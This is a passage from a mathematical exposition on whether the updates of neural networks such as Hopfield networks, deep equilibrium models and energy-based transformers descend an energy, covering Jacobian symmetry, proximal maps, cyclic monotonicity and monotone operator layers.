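An iteration can lower an objective at every update without approaching a minimum. For example, the update f(z) = 2z is a gradient step on E(z) = −½‖z‖². From any starting state except the origin, every update lowers E, but E has no minimum and the state diverges.

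### Energies behind an asymmetric Jacobian

The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. Many simple networks use the update

z ← σ(Wz + b),

where σ applies an increasing function such as tanh to each unit separately. The entry wᵢⱼ of W is the weight with which unit j influences unit i. Each row of J_f is the matching row of W multiplied by the slope of σ at that unit. The slopes usually differ between units, so J_f is usually asymmetric even if W is symmetric. Take two units with w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1, no weights from a unit to itself, and b = (0, 2). At z = 0 the slopes of tanh are 1 and 0.07, and

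J_f = [[0, 1], [0.07, 0]].

The gradient claim is false, but the metric claim holds for networks with symmetric weights, with a well-known energy as the objective. The eigenvalues here are about ±0.27. They are real, as they must be at a fixed point if the metric claim is true.

Changing the scale of a unit can create asymmetry too. As *Frame Soft Shrinkage as Proximity Operator* (2019) notes, a gradient depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. For the linear update z ← Wz + b, suppose that we describe the state by uᵢ = √dᵢ·zᵢ, with positive numbers dᵢ. The weights become wᵢⱼ√(dᵢ/dⱼ), and they are symmetric exactly when

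dᵢwᵢⱼ = dⱼwⱼᵢ for every pair of units.

Both weights of a pair must therefore have the same sign or both be zero. With three units there is one further condition. Multiplying the equations for the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1) cancels the scales and leaves

w₁₂·w₂₃·w₃₁ = w₁₃·w₃₂·w₂₁.

If all six weights are nonzero and their signs match, this equation is also sufficient. The first two pairs fix the ratios between the scales, and the equation ensures that the third pair is consistent with those ratios.

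For example, let w₁₂ = 0.2, w₂₁ = 0.4, w₂₃ = 0.3, w₃₂ = 0.1, w₃₁ = 0.2 and w₁₃ = 0.3. The two weights between each pair of units differ, but the products w₁₂w₂₃w₃₁ and w₂₁w₃₂w₁₃ are both 0.012. The scales d = (2, 1, 3) make the weights symmetric, with values of about 0.28 between units 1 and 2, 0.17 between units 2 and 3, and 0.24 between units 1 and 3. If we raise w₃₁ to 0.4, the first product becomes 0.024 and no choice of scales makes the weights symmetric. In larger networks, the two products must be equal around every ring of connected units. The same condition on W also gives the nonlinear network an energy.

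Kolmogorov's criterion for reversible Markov chains has the same form, with jump rates in place of weights. The previous section's one-way chain fails it because the product of the rates is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other.

If an update fails this condition, rescaling each unit separately can't make it symmetric, but a change of coordinates that mixes units may still do so. The sheared bowl of the previous section, f(z) = (0.8z₁ − 0.2z₂, 0.6z₂), has off-diagonal weights of −0.2 and 0, so no rescaling makes it symmetric, but mixing the two units does. A linear change of coordinates can make a linear map symmetric exactly when all the map's eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors span the whole space. The spiralling map has complex eigenvalues, so no such change exists for it.

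A third source of asymmetry is a gain that varies with the state, as in r(z) = m(z)∇E(z). Let K be the antisymmetric part of J_r. Querol and colleagues show that a smooth residual has this form near a state where r is not zero exactly when uᵀKv = 0 for all vectors u and v perpendicular to r, throughout a neighbourhood of that state.

In the plane, only one direction is perpendicular to r, so the condition always holds. For instance, the spiralling map's residual is ‖z‖² times the gradient of 0.5 ln‖z‖ − 0.4θ, the car-park function from above. The residual has this form in any small region away from the origin, but not all the way around the origin. If we add a third unit that halves at every update, independently of the other two, the condition fails at every state with z₃ ≠ 0. The residual is then not a positive multiple of a gradient in even a small region around such a state. Two-dimensional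 illustrations can therefore make learned fields look closer to gradients than they would be in higher dimensions.

### Proximal maps

Gradient steps are not the only updates that minimize a function. Given a penalty φ, its proximal map sends z to the point u that minimizes

φ(u) + ½‖u − z‖².

The output is a compromise between a low penalty and staying close to z. For a single number with penalty |u|, the proximal map moves z towards zero by one, or all the way to zero if z lies between −1 and 1. Since u = z is one of the candidates,

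φ(f(z)) + ½‖f(z) − z‖² ≤ φ(z).

Each application that moves the state therefore lowers φ whenever φ(z) is finite, without any condition on a step size.

In 1965 Moreau characterized these maps in *Proximité et dualité dans un espace hilbertien*. A map defined on the whole space is the proximal map of a convex function exactly when it satisfies two conditions. It must be nonexpansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two states, and it must be the gradient of a convex function. (The precise statement also requires φ to be lower semicontinuous, a mild form of continuity.) Moreau also showed that the fixed points are the minimizers of φ, and that the residual is the gradient of the function

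min over u of φ(u) + ½‖u − z‖²,

now called the Moreau envelope. A proximal step on φ is thus a gradient step of size one on its envelope.

For linear maps, the theorem means that a nonexpansive matrix is a proximal map exactly when it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues (Combettes, 2018, *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization*). The spiralling map is nonexpansive but not symmetric, so it is not the proximal map of any convex function.

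Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, extended the theorem to penalties that need not be convex. A smooth map on an open convex domain is the proximal map of some penalty exactly when, at every state, its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Some shrinkage rules from signal processing reduce each coefficient by an amount that depends on its neighbours, and these rules had worked well in algorithms designed for proximal maps. Gribonval and Nikolova proved that two of them, windowed group-LASSO and persistent empirical Wiener shrinkage, are not the proximal map of any penalty unless the neighbourhoods reduce to groups that do not overlap.

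*Characterizations of inexact proximal operators* (2026) restates a bound on how far the penalty φ can be from convex. If f stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then φ(u) + ½(1 − 1/L)‖u‖² is convex. When L = 1, the added term is zero and φ itself is convex, which is Moreau's case.

If J_f is symmetric everywhere, its eigenvalues determine what kind of minimization the iteration performs. The conditions in this table become stricter from top to bottom.

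| Eigenvalues of J_f at every state | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above −1 by a fixed margin | Each update lowers the E whose gradient is r | f(z) = −0.5z, with E(z) = 0.75‖z‖² |
| Zero or more | f is also the proximal map of a penalty φ | f(z) = 2z, with φ(u) = −0.25‖u‖² |
| Between zero and one | φ is convex | f(z) = 0.64z, with φ(u) ≈ 0.28‖u‖² |

### Testing a list of recorded states

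A researcher may have only a list of states and the residuals measured there. Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, gave a condition that applies directly to such data. Choose any states z₀, z₁, …, zₙ and go round them in order, returning to z₀ at the end. The residual is cyclically monotone if, for every such loop,

r(z₀)·(z₁ − z₀) + r(z₁)·(z₂ − z₁) + … + r(zₙ)·(z₀ − zₙ) ≤ 0.

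By Rockafellar's theorem, a continuous r defined on the whole space is the gradient of a convex function exactly when r is cyclically monotone. The theorem also covers convex functions with corners, where several slopes are possible at one point.

The condition is necessary because a convex function lies above its tangents, so each term is at most the difference in E between two successive states, and those differences sum to zero around the loop. For the converse, Rockafellar fixes z₀ and defines the energy E(z) as the largest total along any chain of states from z₀ to z. He describes the condition as a discrete substitute for the requirement that integrals around closed circuits vanish. For a finite list of states, a standard shortest-path algorithm can check all loops at once.

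How many states a loop needs depends on how strongly the residual turns. For the spiralling map, take evenly spaced states on the unit circle and visit them clockwise:

| States in the loop | Rockafellar's sum |
|---|---|
| 3 | −1.21 |
| 4 | −0.40 |
| 5 | +0.17 |
| 8 | +1.09 |
| 100 | +2.41 |

The sum approaches 0.8π as the number of states grows. If the sum is positive, r is not the gradient of a convex function, so the test detects the rotation with the pentagon but not with the square.

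The spiralling map satisfies the inequality on every loop of four states, so trying a different one would not have revealed a violation. This follows from a result by Edgar Asplund on rotations of the plane, which Bartz, Bauschke and colleagues (2005) prove simply in *Fitzpatrick functions, cyclic monotonicity and Rockafellar's antiderivative*. A rotation by 180/n degrees satisfies the inequality for all loops of n states but violates it for some loop of n + 1. The residual of the spiralling map is z turned by about 39 degrees and shortened, and 39 degrees is less than 180/4 = 45 degrees. Rockafellar had thought it plausible that testing loops of n + 1 states would always be enough in n dimensions, but in the plane the spiralling map satisfies the inequality on every loop of three states.

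A positive sum does not prove that r rotates, because a nonconvex energy can also produce one. For example, the residual −z is the gradient of −½‖z‖², but it fails the test on loops of two states. If the curvature of E never falls below −c, a researcher can instead test r(z) + cz, which is the gradient of the convex function E(z) + ½c‖z‖². But the added term makes rotation harder to detect. With c = 2, a loop needs at least 20 states to detect rotation in the spiralling map.

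### Estimating asymmetry in a large network

A language model that stores 1,000 numbers for each of 1,000 words has a state with a million coordinates. The Jacobian of its update has a trillion entries, too many to compute one by one. Reehorst and Schniter could compute the whole matrix because they worked with image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They raised and lowered one pixel at a time by a small amount and recorded how the denoiser's output changed.

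For larger networks, researchers use random probes. Draw a vector v whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Software for automatic differentiation can compute Jv by carrying the direction v forwards through the network, and Jᵀv by carrying it backwards, as in training. Neither calculation builds J itself. The average over many probes is

E‖Jv − Jᵀv‖² = ‖J − Jᵀ‖²,

where E here denotes an average and ‖·‖² of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The equation holds because vvᵀ averages to the identity matrix. It is an application of Hutchinson's trace estimator, and both *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) and Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, use it to measure asymmetry in generative models.

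The number of probes needed does not grow with the size of the network's state. The estimate is noisiest when all the asymmetry lies in a single plane, where the standard deviation of one probe equals the quantity being estimated. A hundred probes therefore give a standard error of at most 10% of that quantity at a given state.

The raw number is hard to interpret. Multiplying the residual by ten makes ‖J − Jᵀ‖² a hundred times larger but has no bearing on whether the residual is a gradient. Researchers therefore divide by ‖J‖², which the same probes can estimate. Expanding the square gives

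‖J − Jᵀ‖²/‖J‖² = 2 − 2 tr(J²)/‖J‖²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since tr(J²) always lies between −‖J‖² and ‖J‖², the ratio runs from 0 to 4. It is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 4 for an antisymmetric one, and it is close to 2 for a large matrix of independent random entries with mean zero.

Published values use several scales. Reehorst and Schniter report the ratio itself, while Chao and colleagues divide it by four so that it lies between 0 and 1. Querol and colleagues divide the size of the antisymmetric part by the size of the symmetric part, without squaring. On these three scales, the spiralling map scores 1.56, 0.39 and 0.8.

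The ratio also depends on whether J is the Jacobian of f or of r, because the two have the same numerator but different denominators. If we damp the spiralling map with η = 0.1, so that the state moves only a tenth of the way at each update, the ratio for the residual remains 1.56, because damping multiplies all of J_r by the same number. The ratio for the update map drops to 0.007, because its Jacobian is now close to the identity. The residual's ratio is therefore the better guide to whether an iteration follows a gradient. Reehorst and Schniter computed the ratio for the denoiser f, so their values are not directly comparable with those for generative models, where researchers usually measure the field that moves the state.

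These estimates apply only to the states tested. A clearly asymmetric Jacobian at one state refutes the gradient claim, but symmetric Jacobians at finitely many states don't prove it. The ratio can also be small when the update has a rotation that matters. In a network of 1,000 units where two follow the spiralling map and each of the others halves at every update, the ratio for the residual is 0.005, but the complex eigenvalues of the two spiralling units rule out the metric claim at the fixed point. The sheared bowl has a much larger ratio, 0.33, yet it descends an ordinary energy in other coordinates. A measured ratio is therefore more informative alongside the eigenvalues of J_f near the fixed point.

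## Networks built so that an energy exists

The tests so far are for networks whose energy, if any, is unknown. A designer can instead write down an energy first and then restrict the network so that its updates lower that energy.

### Hopfield's energy

John Hopfield did this for a model of memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). In the simplest version of his network, each unit is either +1 or −1, the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), and no unit has a weight to itself. Units update one at a time. An update of unit i computes its total input

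hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ

and sets zᵢ to the sign of hᵢ, or leaves it alone if hᵢ is zero. The energy is

E(z) = −½zᵀWz − bᵀz.

Because the weights are symmetric, the terms of E that contain zᵢ add up to −zᵢhᵢ. If zᵢ changes by Δ while the other units stay the same, E changes by −Δhᵢ. Unit i changes only to match the sign of hᵢ, so Δ and hᵢ have the same sign and E falls. A network of n units has only 2ⁿ states, so E cannot keep falling, and the run ends at a fixed point. Hopfield chose the weights so that stored memories were fixed points. A run that starts from a damaged copy of a memory can then recover the original.

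Deep equilibrium models and looped transformers usually update all units at once, which the proof does not cover. Take two units with b = 0 and W = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so that each unit takes the other's value. Starting from (1, −1), joint updates alternate between (−1, 1) and (1, −1) forever. The energy, E = −z₁z₂, is 1 in both states. If unit 1 instead updates alone from (1, −1), the state becomes (−1, −1), E drops to −1, and further updates change nothing.

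With symmetric weights, a cycle of two states is the worst that joint updates can produce, unless some input is exactly zero. To see why, consider a function of two successive states:

−zₖ₊₁ᵀWzₖ − bᵀ(zₖ₊₁ + zₖ).

One more update changes the energy by −(zₖ₊₂ − zₖ)ᵀ(Wzₖ₊₁ + b). Each entry of zₖ₊₂ has the same sign as the matching entry of Wzₖ₊₁ + b, so this change is negative until zₖ₊₂ = zₖ.

In the Boltzmann machine, a random version of the network, unit i becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2hᵢ)). Dai and Du explain that this network never settles, but in the long run visits each state with probability proportional to exp(−E).

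### Graded units

Hopfield extended the energy to units with a continuous range of values in a second paper in 1984. Each unit has an internal level uᵢ and an output zᵢ = σ(uᵢ), where σ is an increasing function such as tanh. The levels follow u̇ = −u + Wz + b, and the energy gains a term:

E(z) = −½zᵀWz − bᵀz + Σᵢ ∫₀^{zᵢ} σ⁻¹(s) ds.

The derivative of E with respect to zᵢ is uᵢ − hᵢ, which equals −u̇ᵢ. So E changes at the rate −Σᵢ σ′(uᵢ)u̇ᵢ², which is never positive. All units now move at the same time, but they move continuously and cannot overshoot.

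Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg had already found an energy for a wider class of networks in 1983. With a slight change of notation, their equations are

u̇ᵢ = aᵢ(uᵢ)[gᵢ(uᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼσⱼ(uⱼ)],

where the aᵢ are positive, the weights are symmetric and the σⱼ are increasing. The energy is

−½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼσᵢ(uᵢ)σⱼ(uⱼ) − Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ(s)σᵢ′(s) ds,

and it falls at the rate Σᵢ aᵢσᵢ′[…]², where the square brackets contain the same expression as in the equation for u̇ᵢ. Setting aᵢ = 1 and gᵢ(u) = bᵢ − u gives Hopfield's network.

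The 1984 energy E also explains why the metric claim holds for the update z ← σ(Wz + b) with symmetric weights. With h = Wz + b, the gradient of E has entries σ⁻¹(zᵢ) − hᵢ, and the residual r(z) has entries zᵢ − σ(hᵢ). Each residual entry equals the matching gradient entry times the average slope of σ between hᵢ and σ⁻¹(zᵢ), which is positive because σ is increasing. So r(z) = M(z)∇E(z), where M(z) is the diagonal matrix of these slopes. If the weights become symmetric only after rescaling, so that dᵢwᵢⱼ = dⱼwⱼᵢ, multiplying the terms of E for unit i by dᵢ gives an energy for that network.

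### Equilibrium layers that solve a convex problem

A stronger result holds when σ is the proximal map of a convex function φ. By Moreau's theorem, any function of one variable whose slope stays between zero and one qualifies, which includes tanh, the logistic function and ReLU, the function max(0, v). Suppose also that W is symmetric and that I − W is positive semidefinite, which means that no eigenvalue of W exceeds one. Then the fixed points of z = σ(Wz + b) are exactly the minimizers of

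F(z) = ½zᵀ(I − W)z − bᵀz + φ(z).

The proof uses the fact that σ(v) is the point u that minimizes φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖². A point u is this minimizer exactly when v − u is a slope of φ at u. (At a corner, φ has several slopes.) Setting u = z and v = Wz + b shows that z is a fixed point exactly when Wz + b − z is a slope of φ at z. Because W is symmetric, the quadratic part of F has gradient (I − W)z − b, so this condition holds exactly when zero is a slope of F at z. Since F is convex, this happens exactly at its minimizers.

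For a smooth σ, F is Hopfield's 1984 energy in a different form, because ∫σ⁻¹ equals φ(z) + ½‖z‖² up to a constant. The limit on W is new, and it makes the energy convex. Storing several memories requires a nonconvex energy with a separate minimum for each one. For example, the one-unit network z ← tanh(2z) has W = 2 and fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. The outer two are minima of F and could store two memories, while 0 is a maximum. If W is between zero and one, 0 is the only fixed point.

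The theorem locates the fixed points but does not guarantee that the iteration approaches them. For that, fix z and let G(u) = φ(u) + ½‖u − Wz − b‖², which has its minimum at f(z). The quadratic term makes G at least as curved as ½‖u‖², so G(z) ≥ G(f(z)) + ½‖r(z)‖². Apart from a constant, F(u) equals G(u) − ½(u − z)ᵀW(u − z). Combining these facts gives

F(f(z)) ≤ F(z) − ½rᵀ(I + W)r.

Each full update that moves the state therefore lowers F if every eigenvalue of W is above −1. An eigenvalue of exactly −1 breaks this guarantee, as the two-unit example shows, where W has such an eigenvalue. If clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 replaces the sign function there, σ is a proximal map, but units that start at (1, −1) still alternate forever between that state and (−1, 1). Moving halfway at each update would take them to the minimum at (0, 0) in one step.

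ReLU maps v to the nearest number that is not negative. It is the proximal map of the function φ that is zero when all entries are nonnegative and infinite otherwise. A ReLU layer of this kind therefore solves a quadratic program:

minimize ½zᵀ(I − W)z − bᵀz subject to z ≥ 0.

Consider two units that inhibit each other, with W = [[0, −0.5], [−0.5, 0]] and b = (1, 0.2).

| Updates | State | F |
|---|---|---|
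| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | −0.42 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0) | −0.495 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |

The state (1, 0) is a fixed point, since Wz + b = (1, −0.3) and ReLU turns the −0.3 into zero. Without the constraint, the minimum would be at (1.2, −0.4).

### Objectives recovered from equilibrium models

The Jacobian of σ(Wz + b) is usually asymmetric, so such a layer follows its energy only in a fitted geometry. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, removed the asymmetry by applying the same matrix twice:

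f(z) = Wᵀσ(Wz + Ux + b).

The Jacobian is now WᵀDW, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Here D is the diagonal matrix of σ's slopes. If the slopes are at most one and W does not stretch any vector, f is a proximal map and the residual is an ordinary gradient. For other increasing activations with bounded slope, dividing the output by a large enough constant also makes f a proximal map. Xie and colleagues express the objective as ψ*(z) − ½‖z‖², where ψ is the function whose gradient is f and ψ*(z) is the maximum over v of zᵀv − ψ(v). This formula holds for every input x. They also give the objective in closed form for ReLU with an invertible W.

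The objective is harder to find when the update consists of several such blocks in sequence, each moving the state a fraction α of the way to that block's output, because a composition of proximal maps is usually not a proximal map. Xie and colleagues treat the outputs of all the blocks as one long state. With two blocks, the fixed point minimizes a convex function containing one term for each block and a coupling term, ½‖z₁ − z₀‖². With three or more, the coupling runs one way around a ring, from each block to the next, and is not the gradient of any function. The fixed point then solves a monotone inclusion, a condition that generalizes "the gradient is zero". For three blocks, the coupling's complex eigenvalues are 1.5 ± 0.87i, the same as for the one-way Markov chain apart from the sign. The rotation these eigenvalues represent disappears only in the limit as α goes to zero, where Xie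 and colleagues recover a convex objective, so their suggestion that one can still loosely treat the fixed point as a minimizer is true only in that limit.

In their experiments, the networks without a proven objective were more accurate. A five-block network classified 87.4% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with α = 0.8, but only 58.4% with α = 0.01, close to the limit where an objective exists. Slow convergence may explain part of this gap, since with α = 0.01 the 20 passes would cover only about 63% of the distance even to a stationary target. But accuracy was no better at α = 0.1 (56.8%), where 20 passes would be ample.

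Tsuchida, Yong and colleagues (2022), in *Declarative Nets That Are Equilibrium Models*, started from a statistical problem and derived the layer from it. The problem is to estimate a smooth function from noisy observations y at known locations. A kernel matrix K records how similar each pair of locations is, and a number λ sets the strength of the penalty on rough functions. In the basic case, maximizing the likelihood minus this penalty leads to the fixed-point equation

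z = σ(−(K/λ)z + (K/λ)y),

where z contains the estimated means at the locations. The type of noise determines σ. Gaussian noise gives the identity function, and yes-or-no observations give the logistic function. In the Gaussian case the fixed point is K(K + λI)⁻¹y, the fitted values of a standard method called kernel ridge regression.

Here W = −K/λ is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, so the convex result applies. But the restriction is severe, because the kernel fixes all the weights, and the weights on the state are the negative of those on the input. Tsuchida and colleagues use the formula to set a network's initial weights. In 5,000 short training runs on removing noise from images, this gave lower test errors and more stable training than random initial weights. Ordinary training can then change the weights, and nothing keeps them symmetric or tied to a kernel, so the trained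 network may no longer solve the statistical problem. A follow-up, *Deep equilibrium models as estimators for continuous latent variables* (2022), similarly derives equilibrium models from extensions of principal component analysis.

### Attention with an energy

Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a weighted average of the value vectors that belong to the keys. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues derived a form of it from an energy in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020). Let the keys x₁, …, x_N be stored patterns and let the query be the state z. The energy is

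E(z) = ½‖z‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢᵀz),

where β is a positive number. Its gradient is z − Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where the weights pᵢ are proportional to exp(β xᵢᵀz) and add up to one. A gradient step of size one therefore replaces z with Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, which is attention with the keys as values. The curvature of E is never above one, so each update lowers E by at least ½‖r(z)‖². Standard attention multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and this energy does not cover that step.

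For the two patterns 1 and −1 on a line, the update is z ← tanh(βz). With β = 2, this is the one-unit memory from above, and a run that starts on either side of zero ends near the pattern on that side. With β at or below one, all runs end at zero, the average of the patterns. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) describes the iteration as converging to the global minima of the energy. This is too strong, because with β = 2 a run that starts at zero stays there, at a local maximum of the energy.

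This energy assumes that the keys stay fixed. In a transformer, every token (the vector for a word or an image patch) supplies both a query and a key, so repeated updates move the keys too. Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, therefore designed an energy for all tokens together. Each token x_A first passes through layer normalization, which centres and rescales it to g_A. Its query is q_A = W_Q g_A and its key is k_A = W_K g_A. With a single set of queries and keys, the attention part of the energy is

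−(1/β) Σ_C log Σ_{B≠C} exp(β k_B·q_C).

A further part of the energy is low when tokens resemble learned patterns. The tokens follow ẋ = −∂E/∂g, and the energy changes at the rate

−Σ_A (∂E/∂g_A)ᵀ M_A (∂E/∂g_A),

where M_A is the Jacobian of the normalization. M_A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the energy cannot rise along the flow. In practice the network takes discrete steps, which have to be small enough.

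This design changes the standard transformer block in several ways. The value of token B has to be W_Qᵀk_B instead of a separately learned projection. In the feedforward part of the block, which processes each token separately, the second matrix has to be the transpose of the first. Attention and the feedforward part act in parallel, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The largest change is an additional attention term, which doubles the arithmetic for attention. Token A appears in the energy through its own query and also as a key in the other tokens' sums, and differentiating those sums gives the term that standard attention lacks.

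Hoover and colleagues trained the network to fill in images with half of their patches missing. It reproduced textures well but struggled with global structure, and in one case it failed to restore both eyes of a dog. It also classified graphs more accurately than earlier methods on seven of eight collections, mostly of molecules and proteins. The graph classifier used a stack of several blocks, each repeated several times, so the proof of descent applies to each block but not to the whole stack.

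### Energies for language models

Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Because this influence runs one way, the Energy Transformer's shared energy is no longer guaranteed to fall. In *NRGPT* (2025), Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues gave each token its own energy, which depends on that token and the ones before it. The first token's energy falls from the start. Each later token's energy can rise while earlier tokens are still changing, but can only fall once they have settled. The sheared bowl has the same one-way influence between its coordinates, and its iteration still descends an energy in another geometry. Causal models may therefore also have a shared energy, but the NRGPT proof does not provide one.

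The proof also requires the matrix that multiplies each gradient to be a multiple of the scaling inside the normalization. Dehmamy and colleagues found that models that meet this condition do not necessarily perform best. They compared NRGPT with an ordinary GPT, which has separate weights for each layer, and with a recurrent GPT, which repeats one layer. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better) on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

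| Model | Same width: parameters | Same width: loss | Similar size: parameters | Similar size: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 124 million | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 |
| Recurrent GPT | 85 million | 3.45 | 126 million | 3.08 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.47 | 128 million | 3.30 |

At similar size, repeating one layer adds 0.15 to the loss, and deriving that layer from an energy adds another 0.22. The second increase lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 20%. Some of that increase may reflect tuning, since NRGPT was more sensitive to its training settings. NRGPT also needs up to twice as much arithmetic per update as a recurrent GPT with the same number of parameters.

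Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) used energies more modestly in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* and lost much less accuracy. Each layer has its own energy and takes one or two gradient steps on it while the earlier tokens are held fixed. This requires the key matrix to equal the value matrix, the query matrix to equal the output matrix, and the feedforward matrices to share weights. Attention then needs about half the usual parameters, and the feedforward part about two thirds. At around a hundred million parameters, the models matched comparable versions of Llama, a standard transformer design. Taking two steps per layer helped, but three or more brought no consistent gain.

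These results show that sharing weights within a layer reduces performance only slightly at this size. They leave open whether a network could descend a single energy from input to output with as little loss, because the energy changes from layer to layer and no layer runs until it settles. Even within a layer, some of their models may not descend the energy, because they multiply the gradient by a learned symmetric matrix that need not be positive definite. Xu and colleagues also had to replace rotary embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, because these complicate the derivation.

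Hardware that follows the flow in continuous time does not have the step-size problem. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that does this for a causal version of the Energy Transformer.

### What the energy is good for

If each iteration is guaranteed to lower the energy, the network cannot cycle, and the energy can signal when to stop. Dehmamy and colleagues warn that this signal is unreliable in the language model NRGPT while all tokens change in parallel, and freezing the earlier tokens first would lose the speed of parallel processing.

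When the objective is explicit, designers can also edit it. Xie and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the state to their objective, which amounts to adding one more layer to the update. Stronger penalties made the fixed points smaller, as intended, and accuracy was slightly higher with a moderate penalty than with none.

The energy can also score candidate answers to the same input. Adding any function of the input alone to E(z, x) leaves every update unchanged, so training that depends only on where the updates lead gives no reason to compare energies across inputs. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) uses the energy in NRGPT as a measure of the effort of processing each word. This use needs separate evidence from human readers, because the proof of descent does not establish how energies compare between words.

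These benefits require giving up one-way influence inside the loop. In the layer z = σ(Wz + b) with symmetric W, if the slopes of σ at the fixed point are all positive, a small change in b moves the fixed point by (D⁻¹ − W)⁻¹ times that change, where D is the diagonal matrix of those slopes. This matrix is symmetric, so the layer cannot reproduce the unequal responses of the spiralling map. Unrestricted input and output layers can give the whole network such responses, but the loop itself remains restricted. Another option is to have an ordinary transformer output the energy as a single number, then search for a low-energy answer by gradient descent. Dehmamy and colleagues describe the Energy-Based Transformers of Alexi Gladstone and colleagues (2025) in these terms. The weights can then be asymmetric, but each descent step requires differentiating through the whole transformer.

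None of this ties the energy to the error that training reduces. Hoover and colleagues trained the Energy Transformer to reduce the difference between the reconstructed and original images, and the energy affected that difference only through the updates that produced the reconstruction. The energy can even fall from one update to the next while the error rises. Suppose the two-unit ReLU network above outputs z₁ and the correct answer is 1. The first update makes the output exactly 1, but the second changes it to 0.9 while lowering F from −0.42 to −0.495.

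## Fixed points that are a balance and not a minimum

With symmetric weights, any two units influence each other equally. In the spiralling map, raising z₁ raises the next value of z₂, but raising z₂ lowers the next value of z₁. This map's residual is not the gradient of any energy, but we can describe the map exactly as a game.

### One function, two players

Take the function

L(z) = ¼z₁² + 0.4z₁z₂ − ¼z₂².

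Player 1 controls z₁ and takes gradient steps that lower L. Player 2 controls z₂ and takes gradient steps that raise it. With a step size of one, their moves are

z₁ ← z₁ − ∂L/∂z₁ = 0.5z₁ − 0.4z₂

z₂ ← z₂ + ∂L/∂z₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂,

which together are the spiralling map. The origin is the lowest point of L along the z₁ axis and the highest along the z₂ axis, so neither player can do better by moving alone. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. L does not fall steadily on the way there. In a run from (1, 0) it starts at 0.25, drops to 0.10 and −0.02, and then climbs back above zero.

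For a given z₂, L is smallest at z₁ = −0.8z₂, and for a given z₁, L is largest at z₂ = 0.8z₁. These values are the players' best responses, and the spiralling map moves each coordinate halfway from its current value to its best response. *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science* (2020) defines Nash equilibria in general as the fixed points of the map that sends each state to the players' best responses.

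Some games reduce to minimization. *Monotone Operator Methods for Nash Equilibria in Non-Potential Games* (Briceño-Arias and Combettes, 2011) distinguishes potential games, in which a single function can represent the losses of all players. Minimizing that function gives an equilibrium. The running example is not a potential game, because such a function would have the residual as its gradient, and no function does.

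Every continuous update can be described as a game with one player per coordinate, so the description is not informative by itself. With all other coordinates held fixed, the residual rᵢ is a function of zᵢ alone, so it has an antiderivative, which can serve as the loss of the player who controls zᵢ. The running example has more structure because L is convex in z₁ and concave in z₂. Rockafellar proved in 1970 that the residual of any such two-player game is monotone.

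### Monotone residuals

A residual is monotone if

(r(u) − r(v))·(u − v) ≥ 0

for every pair of states u and v. This is Rockafellar's loop condition restricted to loops of two states. The gradient of a convex function passes it for loops of every length, but a monotone residual may fail for longer ones. For the spiralling map, the left side is exactly 0.5‖u − v‖². The part of the residual that rotates the state is perpendicular to u − v and contributes nothing, so monotonicity cannot detect it.

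A residual is strongly monotone with margin m > 0 if the left side is at least m‖u − v‖². Any contraction with factor q has a strongly monotone residual, with m = 1 − q. The converse is false, because the map f(z) = (−2z₂, 2z₁) doubles all distances, yet its residual is strongly monotone with m = 1.

Many updates involve functions with corners, where several slopes are possible. For these, the condition r(z) = 0 becomes the monotone inclusion

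0 ∈ F(z) + G(z),

where F and G are monotone and G(z) may be a whole set of vectors. If F and G both consist of slopes of convex functions, a solution minimizes the sum of those functions. Otherwise the inclusion states only that F(z) and some vector in G(z) cancel.

Proximal maps generalize in the same way. The map (I + G)⁻¹ is called the resolvent of G. When G gives the slopes of a convex function φ, the resolvent is the proximal map of φ. For other monotone G, the resolvent still never increases distances. The spiralling map is the resolvent of the matrix [[0.22, 0.98], [−0.98, 0.22]], but not the proximal map of any convex function.

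### A layer that always has one fixed point

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, built a deep equilibrium model on this theory. Their layer is z = σ(Wz + b), where b includes the contribution of the input and σ is the proximal map of a convex function φ. As shown earlier for symmetric W, a state z is a fixed point exactly when Wz + b − z is a slope of φ at z. That step did not use the symmetry of W. For any W, the fixed points are therefore the solutions of

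0 ∈ (I − W)z − b + ∂φ(z),

where ∂φ(z) is the set of slopes of φ at z. Symmetry matters only for whether the first part is a gradient.

Winston and Kolter then restrict the weights to the form

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where m is positive and A and B are any square matrices. (This A has nothing to do with the matrix of the spiralling map.) The antisymmetric part B − Bᵀ drops out of dᵀWd, which leaves

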